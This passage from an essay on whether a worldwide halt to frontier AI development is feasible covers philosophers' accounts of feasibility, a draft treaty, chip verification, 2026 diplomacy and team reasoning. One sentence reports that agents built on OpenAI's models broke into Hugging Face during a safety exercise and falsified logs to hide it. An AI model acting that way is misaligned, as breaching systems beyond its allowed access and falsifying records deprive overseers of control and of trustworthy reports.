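A halt passes the binary test easily, since no law of nature prevents every AI developer from shutting down. But some hard constraints are temporary. If nobody has trained inspectors, a halt with inspections is impossible tomorrow but may be possible next year.

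The scalar definition assumes that the agent tries, so other people's motivation is a soft constraint on what the agent can achieve, but the agent's own is not. In Lawford-Smith's example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans emigrate, because he only has to lift the restrictions, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because that depends on him lifting them. Similarly, B's refusal to halt is a soft constraint on A and on campaigners, but not on B.

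This leads to an odd result in year 1 of the four-bloc example. Suppose A's best offer has a one in ten chance of getting B to stop, and B's best offer has the same chance with A. The feasibility of a halt is then only 0.1 for each of them, yet if both chose to stop, a halt that year would be certain. We would also like to know how feasible a halt is for the pair, but Lawford-Smith assesses feasibility only for individuals and for groups with a decision procedure. She doesn't want to call an end to global poverty feasible merely because every country could do something towards it.

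She leaves out an agent's own motivation mainly because she doesn't want to let agents "off the moral hook". Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, defends most of her account but objects that this reason brings morality into a definition meant to be independent of it. Silva instead leaves out motivation by using the simple "would succeed if they tried" account of ability.

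Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, adds that the agent must be able to try. Pedro could easily brush a spider away from his helpless friend if he decided to, but his phobia may keep him from deciding to. Gilabert contrasts this with Estlund's example of people too selfish to bring themselves to stop littering. Estlund thinks they still ought to stop. Gilabert suspects they merely *won't* stop, which is no excuse. A government that rejects a halt because it wants to lead in AI is like the litterers, while one whose parliament is too deadlocked to decide anything is closer to Pedro.

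### Political will as a resource

The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood describe a father who is too lazy to go to his daughter's hockey game. He would get there if he tried, so it seems feasible for him to go. In *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, Wiens (2012) replies that people often call a plan infeasible precisely because nobody has the will to carry it out. An account that assumes everyone tries can't explain why they say this.

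Wiens treats the limits of feasibility as a kind of budget. With $100, you can buy twenty items at $5 or ten at $10, but not both. A society likewise has limited money, technology, institutions and motivation. It can convert some of these into others, for instance by spending money on incentives that make people more willing to cooperate. An outcome is feasible only if people can get from their present resources to a combination that meets all its requirements at once.

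On this account, governments' refusal can show that a halt is infeasible, but only if nothing people can do would create enough political will. Suppose government B would agree to a halt in return for a large payment, and the halt also needs inspectors. If government A can afford both the payment and the inspectors, the halt is feasible even though B refuses today. If A can afford only one of them and nobody else will pay for the other, the halt is infeasible.

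This fits how people talk about politics, but it also lets a government count its own reluctance as an obstacle. Wiens thinks we should settle what feasibility is before asking which duties it limits. Silva objects that resources belong to particular agents. A campaigner for American healthcare reform needs time and money to persuade politicians, whereas a senator can help pass a bill just by voting for it. Likewise, a campaigner may lack the means to change B's policy when B's leader could simply decide to change it.

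### Skill and reasons

The philosopher Zofia Stemplowska thinks the binary test is too permissive. In an example that Silva discusses, a person without medical training performs open-heart surgery and succeeds by sheer luck. It seems wrong to call this feasible, and Stemplowska concludes that knowledge and skill must count. Silva replies that the account already assumes intentional action. But Lawford-Smith's formula requires only a probability above zero, so as written it seems to count the surgery as feasible.

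Stemplowska's constrained account requires that agents know how to act and that they respond suitably to reasons. Governments that wanted a halt but did not know how to detect a secret laboratory could fail the first condition. For governments that refuse a halt, the second condition may depend on what would change their minds. A government that would agree if it saw strong evidence of danger, or a reliable inspection scheme, is unwilling but not unable. It is harder to say this of a government that would continue whatever it was shown.

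Nicholas Southwood notes in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* that Stemplowska, unlike Lawford-Smith, applies feasibility to some groups that are not agents. So one could ask whether a halt is feasible for A and B together before they have a joint procedure.

### What is worth deliberating about

Southwood starts from the purpose of feasibility judgements, which he thinks is to settle which actions are fit for deliberation, much as legal jurisdiction settles what a state can make laws about. Australia can pass a wise or foolish law about mopeds in Australia, but it can't pass a valid law about skateboard helmets in New Zealand. An action is outside an agent's jurisdiction if something insurmountable stops the agent from doing it or deciding to do it, or if deciding to do it wouldn't reliably lead to success. The last condition excludes flukes, as Collins's definition of ability does.

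Someone who is unlikely to do something may still be able to do it. Southwood supposes that he is almost certain never to read the complete works of the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, because a friend has told him that he would find them insufferably dull. Deliberating about it might be a waste of time, but he could still decide to read them. A government can also deliberate about breaking a key election promise, even if breaking it seems politically impossible. So a government that could agree to a halt can't rule it out just by predicting that it will refuse.

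It is less clear what A should make of B's refusal. A can deliberate about closing its own laboratories or proposing a treaty, but it can only predict B's answer. If B is very unlikely to accept, A cannot bring about a halt by its own decision, so a halt may not be fit for deliberation by A alone. It could become fit for deliberation by A and B together if they met and could decide jointly.

Southwood also warns that when an action is wrongly called infeasible, people who believe the claim stop deliberating about the action, so they are unlikely to discover their mistake. If every government dismissed a halt as infeasible, each might never find out what the others would accept.

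### Which facts to hold fixed

These accounts may disagree partly because people use the word "feasible" for different purposes. The philosopher Brian Carey argued in 2025 that judgements of feasibility serve several functions. *The Concept of Feasibility* makes the related argument that a claim about feasibility is precise only once we know which facts it holds fixed.

Its main example is a small party that wants participatory democracy. If the party is deciding whether to assemble a parliamentary majority now, it can reasonably treat what voters want and how many seats each party has as fixed. If those facts rule out success, the effort is probably not worth making. But if the party is deciding whether to campaign to change public opinion, it makes little sense to treat present opinion as fixed.

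"Governments will not agree" may be a good reason for a diplomat to give up on getting a treaty signed this month. For someone planning a ten-year campaign, it describes only the starting point, though the campaigner still has to show that opinion can change soon enough.

### Making a halt feasible later

*Dynamic feasibility* concerns changes in what agents can do, including changes they bring about themselves through what Albertzart calls iterated abilities. Gilabert argues that there are also *dynamic duties* to change our circumstances so that a desirable outcome becomes achievable or easier to achieve. Workers, for example, campaigned for the vote and then used it to press for minimum pay and safer workplaces. For a halt, a dynamic duty might be to train inspectors or develop ways to detect secret projects.

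Gilabert illustrates the choice with four situations. From the present situation, P, people can move to either Q or S. S is better than Q in itself, but people can reach the best outcome, R, only from Q. People who look only one step ahead will choose S and lose the chance of R. With AI, S might be a voluntary safety code that brings some benefit immediately, and Q an inspectorate that achieves little at first but makes a halt possible later.

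Gilabert warns that Q may violate people's rights, lead to a catastrophe, or become permanent instead of leading to R. Q could become permanent if an inspectorate's certificates reassured people so much that they no longer wanted a halt.

According to Silva, Wiens later objected to the idea of dynamic feasibility. Wiens argued that if people can reach an outcome through a long series of steps, it is already feasible, so it is incoherent to say that it will *become* feasible. Silva replies with the example of same-sex marriage in the United States. Support rose from 12.6 per cent in 1988 to 54.9 per cent in 2014, partly because younger generations replaced older ones, and the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015. Silva concludes that legalisation was not highly feasible in the 1980s and became so only later.

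This doesn't fully answer Wiens, who could say that in 1988 it was already feasible to legalise same-sex marriage *by 2015*. The two descriptions are compatible if one gives both the date of the outcome and the date from which one is judging it. Gilabert considers the difference merely terminological. Silva's example still shows that feasibility can rise without anyone trying to raise it, because nobody had to arrange for one generation to replace another. Feasibility can fall just as easily in the four-bloc example, as more powers learn to build dangerous AI.

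Wiens and the political philosopher David Miller also doubt that anyone can judge feasibility far into the future. Silva largely agrees about centuries, but thinks people can sometimes plan decades ahead with *sunrise laws*, which legislators pass now but which take effect years later. The delay can make opponents more willing to accept them. The four blocs could likewise agree in year 1 to a halt that begins in year 3. This would work only if the agreement were hard to repeal, and it would give developers two more years to build dangerous AI.

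### Trying now or building verification first

Suppose that people who want a halt can either try for one now, with a 5% chance of success, or first build a way to verify it. They have a 60% chance of building verification, and a later halt would then have a 40% chance of success. But there is also a 30% chance that a halt becomes impossible in the meantime. All these numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that whether a halt becomes impossible is independent of whether verification succeeds.

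The chance of a halt by the indirect route is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168, more than three times the chance of succeeding now. Using the same numbers, Wiens could say that a later halt is already feasible to degree 0.168, and Gilabert could say that verification would raise the feasibility of a halt from 0.05 to 0.4.

If *c* is the risk that the window closes, the indirect route succeeds with probability 0.24 × (1 − *c*):

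| Risk that the window closes | Chance of a halt if people build verification first | Chance of a halt if they try now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.216 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.168 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.072 | 0.05 |
| 0.79 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.024 | 0.05 |

The routes are equally good when *c* is about 0.79. Above that, people should try now, even though they will probably fail. In Gilabert's starker example, a psychopath will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on the first attempt. The chance is one in 52, but you still ought to draw a card.

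A moderate yearly risk that the window closes can also add up if verification takes a long time. If that risk is 0.3, the indirect route succeeds with probability 0.168 when verification takes one year, 0.118 when it takes two, 0.058 when it takes four and 0.040 when it takes five. With these numbers, a five-year verification project is worse than trying immediately.

People might also try for a halt now and build verification if that fails. If the failed attempt causes no delay and does no harm, their overall chance is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.168, or about 0.21, which is better than either route alone. But if the failure makes governments distrustful enough to halve the chance of a later halt, the total falls to about 0.13, and building verification first would have been better. Trying first is worthwhile only if failure would reduce the later chance by less than about a quarter.

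Gilabert suggests that when people have no idea what the probabilities are and the stakes are extremely high, they might choose the route whose worst possible outcome is least bad. That rule doesn't help here, because the worst outcome of both routes is that nobody stops dangerous AI.

The numbers also depend on who is deciding. Suppose the chance of building verification is 0.6 rather than 1 only because A and B might not cooperate. A campaigner has to include that doubt in the calculation. But if A and B are deciding together, they can choose to cooperate, which raises the 0.6 to 1 and makes their chance of a halt by the indirect route 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

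## What makes a worldwide AI halt harder or easier over time

Whether people should try for a halt now or build verification first depends on how quickly the chance to halt is shrinking. A halt becomes harder if more parties have to stop, if it takes longer to organise or costs more, or if the parties become less willing. The number of parties seems to be growing steadily, while their willingness has both risen and fallen since the summer of 2026.

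### Who would have to stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long a partial halt would last. It contains a draft treaty and was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that favours a halt. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might reach today's frontier in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but everyone else carried on, the next closest developer would probably reach it in a couple of years. Nobody knows how far superintelligence is beyond that frontier.

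Some developers will catch up by training their own models, but others can download one. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, but the difference is too small to show that the lag is growing.

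The lag also depends on what one measures. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's average, the lag would be nearly eight months, which is still short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

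Training a better model still takes a great many chips, even for someone who has downloaded an open one, so the spread of open weights adds fewer parties to a halt on *training* than one might think. The spread matters more if the models people already have are dangerous. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, or can automate much of AI research, a halt has to control the running of models as well as their training. It would then have to cover everyone with a copy and the hardware to run it.

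Training an AI to a given level of capability also takes fewer operations over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of assurance, inspectors must therefore look for chip clusters a third as large each year. Progress can also be sudden. According to the same research, the transformer architecture behind today's language models reduced the operations needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of progress.

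The chip supply makes a halt easier, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that very few companies can make. In November 2026 the United States tightened its export controls further. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the company is headquartered in the United States. The rule is meant to keep Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries' data centres, but it may also limit the number of places where anyone could train a frontier model.

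A halt can also start with an agreement among fewer parties than must eventually stop. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China were worried enough to lead a coalition, they could get nearly every other state to stop, either by persuading it to join or by suppressing its AI projects. If so, A and B could bring in C with offers and threats in year 2 of the four-bloc example. This seems plausible while C depends on them for chips, but much less plausible once C can make its own.

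### A draft treaty and how long it might take

Under the draft treaty, every party promises not to develop superintelligence or allow work that brings it materially closer. The United States and China are the first members of an executive council, which can admit other powerful states. Any country may join, and those that stay out lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them.

The draft limits the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform:

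| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No restriction |

The treaty's limits are strict enough to ban a company from training even GPT-4 again, although people could keep using models that already exist. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and perhaps 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-5 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they describe the numbers as guesses that need more study.

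To verify a halt, intelligence agencies and police would first find the chips by tracing sales records, looking for unusual power consumption, making surprise inspections and listening to whistleblowers. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which are common Nvidia AI chips, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many small firms and university laboratories. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips, because the technology for checking their use remotely is still immature. New chips are easier to track because they come from few factories.

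The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient or the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that the training runs they approve use only known methods. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban still looks like the weakest part of the scheme, because someone can work out a better algorithm without a data centre and may need one only to test it at scale.

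But without the research ban, the limits would soon become ineffective. The next table shows what happens to a capability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today if training keeps needing less compute. Scher and colleagues cite the threefold rate, and the other two are assumptions included to show how much the result depends on the rate.

| Yearly fall in the operations needed | Years until 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after nine years |
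|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Threefold | 4.2 | 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Fivefold | 2.9 | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START nuclear arms treaty in 1991. If an AI treaty took as long, then at the threefold rate, a training run about 20,000 times smaller could produce the same capability by the time it was signed. The parties could lower the limits, but they would then have to monitor far smaller clusters, perhaps eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do that and think it would be wrong to try.

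START may be a poor guide, since frightened governments might move much faster. The paper also suggests working in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures that need less political will than the full treaty. The United States and China in effect tried a very small first stage in September 2026, when they agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The China specialist Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government first needs a domestic system that makes its companies report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. A treaty that requires inspectors in each other's data centres will take much more preparation than this channel.

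A different design for a halt might need fewer inspectors. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make *inference-only* chips, which can run existing models but are practically useless for training new ones. This would put most of the burden on a handful of chip makers. But the training chips already in data centres would remain, and someone would still have to find and monitor them. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the total number of unmonitored chips, including old ones.

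### What a halt would cost

Both proposals let people keep using the AI they already have, so neither would immediately take away the revenue companies earn from it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Anthropic's annual recurring revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. The company was not giving up that $7.5 billion, because it kept selling its current models.

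A long halt would cost much more than a short one, because investors have paid for growth. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, the largest such sale in history. Some of the new shareholders presumably expect better models and would be disappointed by a ten-year halt. Every large investment of this kind adds people with a reason to oppose a halt. Kokotajlo gives a similar example, in which AI systems are so profitable that nobody can slow them down.

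A halt would have other drawbacks for governments. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would require countries to forgo useful capabilities, hurt financial markets, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. How much a government minds these drawbacks depends on its position. The United States would lose its advantage, while China would have to stop before catching up, and each might see the treaty as favouring the other.

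A milder halt would require people to give up less, but it may be easier to break. Because the draft treaty leaves existing chips in use, a country that withdrew might be able to resume dangerous work quickly. If the parties dismantled the chips and the chip factories, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The other countries would have far longer to respond, but they would also have given up most of today's AI.

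Delay also makes a halt harder if it lasts until the models in daily use are themselves dangerous, because a halt then means switching off systems that hospitals and businesses rely on. While the danger still lies in future models, training can stop while current ones keep running, so heavy dependence on them doesn't make a halt much harder.

### Requests for a slowdown and refusals

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter stating that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in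 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare for coordination later. The employees were asking to build verification first rather than try for a halt now.

It was still striking that they signed, since many of them earn their living by improving AI models. A 2025 open letter asked for something stronger, a ban on superintelligence, and had far more signatories, over 50,000 according to the AI Safety Newsletter. But neither letter shows how many people would accept a halt once they had to give something up for it.

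The US government has shown that it can hold back frontier AI companies. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. In both cases officials restricted access to finished models, which is easier than stopping a company from training new ones.

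President Trump has chosen not to use that power to slow development. In September he and President Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue about advanced AI and to the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying that the purpose of the dialogue was to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither promised to slow development. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

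A few days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Auditors might help verify a halt, but the accord doesn't commit any company to halting.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety and talked about superintelligence without going into what it means. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement on military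 decisions could prevent some disasters, but both countries can obey it while developing AI as fast as they like.

The new American chip controls came three days before that meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The controls may keep the number of capable countries down, but they also make it harder for the two most important ones to cooperate. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thinks this leaves Trump less room to deliver what he promises Xi. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

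Some people draw hope from the Cold War. If Anyone Builds It's *Keep the Coalition Large*, from the website of a book that argues for a ban on superintelligence, points out that the two sides set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and agreed on nonproliferation treaties while each still saw the other as a terrible threat. It concludes that campaigners should seek agreement only on superintelligence and leave out other disputes, such as those over AI art or military drones. That seems sensible for building a coalition. But the hotline didn't end the arms race, and an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties.

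Company leaders have meanwhile moved further than governments. In the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei called for a federal law that would require outside testing and let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. He argued that voluntary measures would never bind every company. Hours later, the heads of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. These proposals show some willingness to accept rules, but Congress would have to turn them into law, and other countries would need similar laws.

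### Which changes people can reverse

Most of these obstacles are soft constraints, but a few are hard, at least for a particular kind of halt:

| Obstacle | Kind of constraint | What could remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of open-weight models | Hard, for any halt that depends on recalling them | Control of the hardware needed to run them |
| Knowledge of cheaper training methods | Hard, for any halt that depends on people forgetting them | Limits on further research, and lower limits on training |
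| Chips in unknown places | Soft at first, but harder as they spread | Searches, registers and controls on new chips |
| Lack of inspectors and monitoring equipment | Hard today, but temporary | Training and engineering |
| Investors' and governments' losses | Soft | Compensation, or a halt that leaves existing AI in use |
| Governments' unwillingness | Soft | Elections, evidence of danger, assurance about rivals |

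The first two obstacles only grow, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or make researchers unlearn a technique. A halt is still possible, but this rules out the easier forms, in which inspectors watch only a few large data centres.

New verification tools can make a halt feasible again after it seemed impossible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors can now find a secret cluster one ninth the size needed for dangerous AI. If better algorithms shrink the needed size threefold each year and the inspectors' tools don't improve, that margin disappears in two years. A new tool that can find clusters a tenth as large would then make a halt feasible again, but only for about another two years. To keep a halt feasible indefinitely, either the tools must improve threefold every year or people must stop improving the algorithms. This is why Scher and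 colleagues think a halt has to cover research.

Incidents can change governments' minds much faster than engineers can build tools. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026 and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Nautilus links the alarm that spread among AI insiders in September to incidents like this one. Governments responded with an incident channel and more talks but did not slow development. A worse incident might produce a halt, but it could also convince a government that AI is too powerful a weapon to leave to its rivals. Scher and colleagues fear that as governments recognise AI's strategic importance, they may build secret facilities, which would make a later treaty much harder to verify.

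The effect of an incident may not last. Suppose a disaster makes every major government willing to halt AI development, but the willingness lasts one year, while finding the chips and training inspectors takes three. If that work starts only after the disaster, the willingness will have faded two years before anyone can verify a halt. If it starts two years before the disaster, it will finish just as the willingness runs out. So a government that doesn't want a halt today can still have good reason to pay for the search and the training now, because it may change its mind suddenly.

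## How a group can choose without a central authority

If governments A and B both become willing to halt AI, they still have to agree on the same kind of halt, and no authority above them can choose it for them. In the Hi-Lo game described earlier, each got 2 if both banned large AI projects, 1 if both capped computing power and 0 if they chose differently. Almost anyone would say both should choose the ban, but the standard theory of individual choice can't explain why. Under that theory, A should ban if B will ban and cap if B will cap, so A has to predict B's choice while B is trying to predict A's.

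Blomberg and Petersson's *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation* examines some ways around this and finds that they fail. One is for A to treat B's two choices as equally likely. Banning is then worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 and capping 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so A should ban. But if A knows that B reasons the same way, A should be almost certain that B will ban, which contradicts the even odds assumed at the start. Assuming even odds also leads to poor choices in other games. Suppose two hunters can each catch a hare alone, worth 2, or help to catch a stag, worth 3 to each, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. At even odds, hunting the stag is worth only 1.5 on average, so both hunters settle for hares.

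Each government might expect the other to aim for the ban because it stands out as the best outcome, but Blomberg and Petersson reply that the cap stands out too, as the worse of the two stable outcomes. Even if people tend to pick the best outcome, this predicts their behaviour without showing that it is rational. Making A and B less selfish doesn't help either, because each already wants what is best for both. Even an agreement doesn't fully solve the problem for individual reasoners, since each has a reason to keep it only if it expects the other to.

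### Asking what we should do

The economist Michael Bacharach proposed in his posthumous *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006) that people solve Hi-Lo by *team reasoning*. A asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", sees that the best answer is for both to ban, and does its part. A doesn't have to predict B's choice first, because it is comparing joint actions.

Bacharach thought people do this when they identify with a group, meaning that they see the situation from the group's perspective. Something about the situation prompts them to identify with it, such as noticing how much each person's success depends on the others; they don't choose to. Once they take the group's perspective, it is rational for them to do their part.

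The economist Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed the idea further. They point out that all practical reasoning assumes some unit that acts. Usually that unit is a single person, but logic doesn't require this, so "what should we do?" is no stranger a question than "what should I do?" Sugden thinks team members need some assurance that the others are reasoning the same way before acting on the answer, whereas Bacharach would let them act without it, as long as they allow for the chance that the others are not.

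### Stopping or racing

Team reasoning is more controversial when the parties' interests conflict. Suppose two blocs can each stop AI development or race, with these invented payoffs:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 10 each | A gets −6, B gets 12 |
| A races | A gets 12, B gets −6 | 4 each |

An individual reasoner races because racing gives it a higher payoff whether the other bloc stops (12 against 10) or races (4 against −6). A team reasoner looks instead at the two blocs' average payoff, which is 10 if both stop, 4 if both race and 3 if only one stops. It would stop if it could be sure that the other bloc was a team reasoner too.

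Now suppose that each bloc team-reasons with probability *w*, independently of the other, and otherwise races. If team reasoners stop, then both blocs stop with probability *w*², exactly one stops with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), and both race with probability (1 − *w*)². The average payoff is therefore

10*w*² + 3 × 2*w*(1 − *w*) + 4(1 − *w*)² = 8*w*² − 2*w* + 4.

If both blocs always race, they get 4 each. Stopping beats this only if 8*w*² is greater than 2*w*, so *w* must exceed 1/4. Below that, a team reasoner should race too, because it is too likely that only one bloc would stop.

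The average doesn't show that a bloc that stops does worse than one that races. A bloc that stops can expect 10*w* − 6(1 − *w*), or 16*w* − 6, while one that races can expect 12*w* + 4(1 − *w*), or 8*w* + 4.

| *w* | Average payoff if team reasoners stop | Expected by a bloc that stops | Expected by a bloc that races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | −4.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.25 | 4.00 | −2.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
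| 0.625 | 5.88 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 7.52 | 6.8 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.0 | 12.0 |

When *w* is 0.5, Bacharach's approach recommends stopping, since the average payoff across the two blocs is 5. But a bloc that stops can expect only 2, compared with 4 if everybody raced. It can expect more than 4 only when *w* is above 5/8. A government would find it hard to defend a policy that is good for the two blocs on average but bad for its own citizens. Sugden's demand for assurance protects governments from this, but two governments that are willing to stop may then both race because neither is sure of the other.

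The difficulty grows with the number of parties. If each party has a probability *w* of 0.8 of team-reasoning, the chance that all the blocs needed for a halt do so is 0.64 with two blocs, 0.51 with three and 0.41 with four. With four blocs and twenty outside builders, it is about 0.005. For a 50 per cent chance that all twenty-four parties team-reason, *w* would have to be about 0.97.

These figures assume that each party comes to see itself as part of the group independently of the others. If one event, such as a frightening accident, prompts them all, their decisions will be correlated. In the extreme case, either all the parties team-reason or none does, and the chance that all do stays at 0.8 however many there are. A shared alarm, or talks that all the parties attend, might therefore matter more than how cooperative each party is by nature.

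### Experiments on team reasoning

Several experiments support the idea that identifying with a group makes people cooperate. Blomberg and Petersson cite studies in which researchers created a group identity by reminding people that they belonged to the same community, giving them a common fate, or letting them talk face to face. Robyn Dawes and colleagues ran the studies of discussion, in which people could keep some money or give it up so that others would receive more. Talking beforehand made people more generous to those they had talked with, but not to a separate group. Promises to give were associated with more giving only when everyone in the group had promised.

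But someone who gives up money for the group may care about the other members without reasoning as part of a team. In 2008, Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jonathan Rose tried to isolate team reasoning with games in which the best strategy for the pair differed from the one that individually rational players should choose. Most players chose the team strategy. This is better evidence of team reasoning, though concern for the other player could still explain part of the result.

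Pure coordination games avoid that problem because the players already want the same thing. In 2010, Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues, including Sugden, used such games to compare team reasoning with a rival theory that players guess what an unreflective person would choose and then match it. One of their two experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported the rival theory. They concluded that people's reasoning depends on the context.

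Governments A and B have little in common except that each one's fate depends on the other. Bacharach suggested that such dependence alone could make parties think as a group, but Blomberg and Petersson know of no experiment that has tested this. The existing experiments also involved individuals playing for small stakes, whereas a president who began to think of a rival power as a teammate would still have to persuade a cabinet and a legislature.

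### Shared intentions and shared plans

Team reasoning explains how people can reach the same choice without talking. When they can talk, they usually make plans. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it together, each intends their detailed plans to fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. If one plans to paint it red and the other blue, they have to bargain until their plans fit, but neither needs to be in charge.

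Margaret Gilbert thinks this leaves something out. If two people are walking together and one strides off, the other can rebuke them, which would make no sense if they merely happened to have matching plans. She explains this by a *joint commitment*, which people create by openly expressing their readiness to be committed together, and which none of them can cancel alone. Bratman accepts that people who share an intention usually owe each other something, but he thinks they can share one without any such obligation. For example, two singers could perform a duet on the understanding that either may stop at any time. A halt on those terms would satisfy Bratman's account, but it would be much less stable than one that neither government could leave without the other's consent.

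Governments A and B could share an intention in either sense, since they can negotiate and announce what they have decided. Billions of people can't share one in Bratman's sense, because most of them have no intention about AI and don't know what the others intend. Gilbert thinks that even the members of a large political society can be jointly committed without knowing each other, provided that people in general have openly expressed their readiness to be committed and everybody knows it. But people around the world have not done anything like this about AI.

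The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro developed an account of "massively shared agency" for cases where Bratman's conditions are too demanding. Many people in a large organisation work for the pay and don't care whether its projects succeed. Shapiro thinks they can still act together if somebody has designed a plan for them, they have access to the parts that concern them, and they accept it enough to follow it. An engineer who shuts down a training run because her employer told her to could be taking part in a halt even if she thinks halting is foolish.

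This could cover millions of people, but only if someone can give them a plan they will accept. No one can do this for the whole world, but it may be enough for a few powers to share an intention and then each use its own authority to plan for the companies and workers in its territory. The four blocs could do this in years 1 to 3 of the four-bloc example. In year 4 they would also need the outside builders, who don't accept anyone's plan.

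### A duty from the group's perspective

Blomberg and Petersson use team reasoning to explain how people who are not a group agent can have a duty together. In their main example, Agnetha and Benny run up to a burning building from opposite sides and can't communicate. If both go to one room, they will save one child. If both go to another, they will save two. If they go to different rooms, no child survives. This is a Hi-Lo game, with children's lives as the payoffs. On Blomberg and Petersson's account, the pair have a duty to save the two children if and only if three conditions hold:

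- Saving the two children is the morally best outcome available.
- Agnetha and Benny are jointly able to do it in the circumstances.
- Each of them is able, in the circumstances, to take the group's perspective, to reason about what the two of them ought to do, and to recognise saving the two children as something they could do together.

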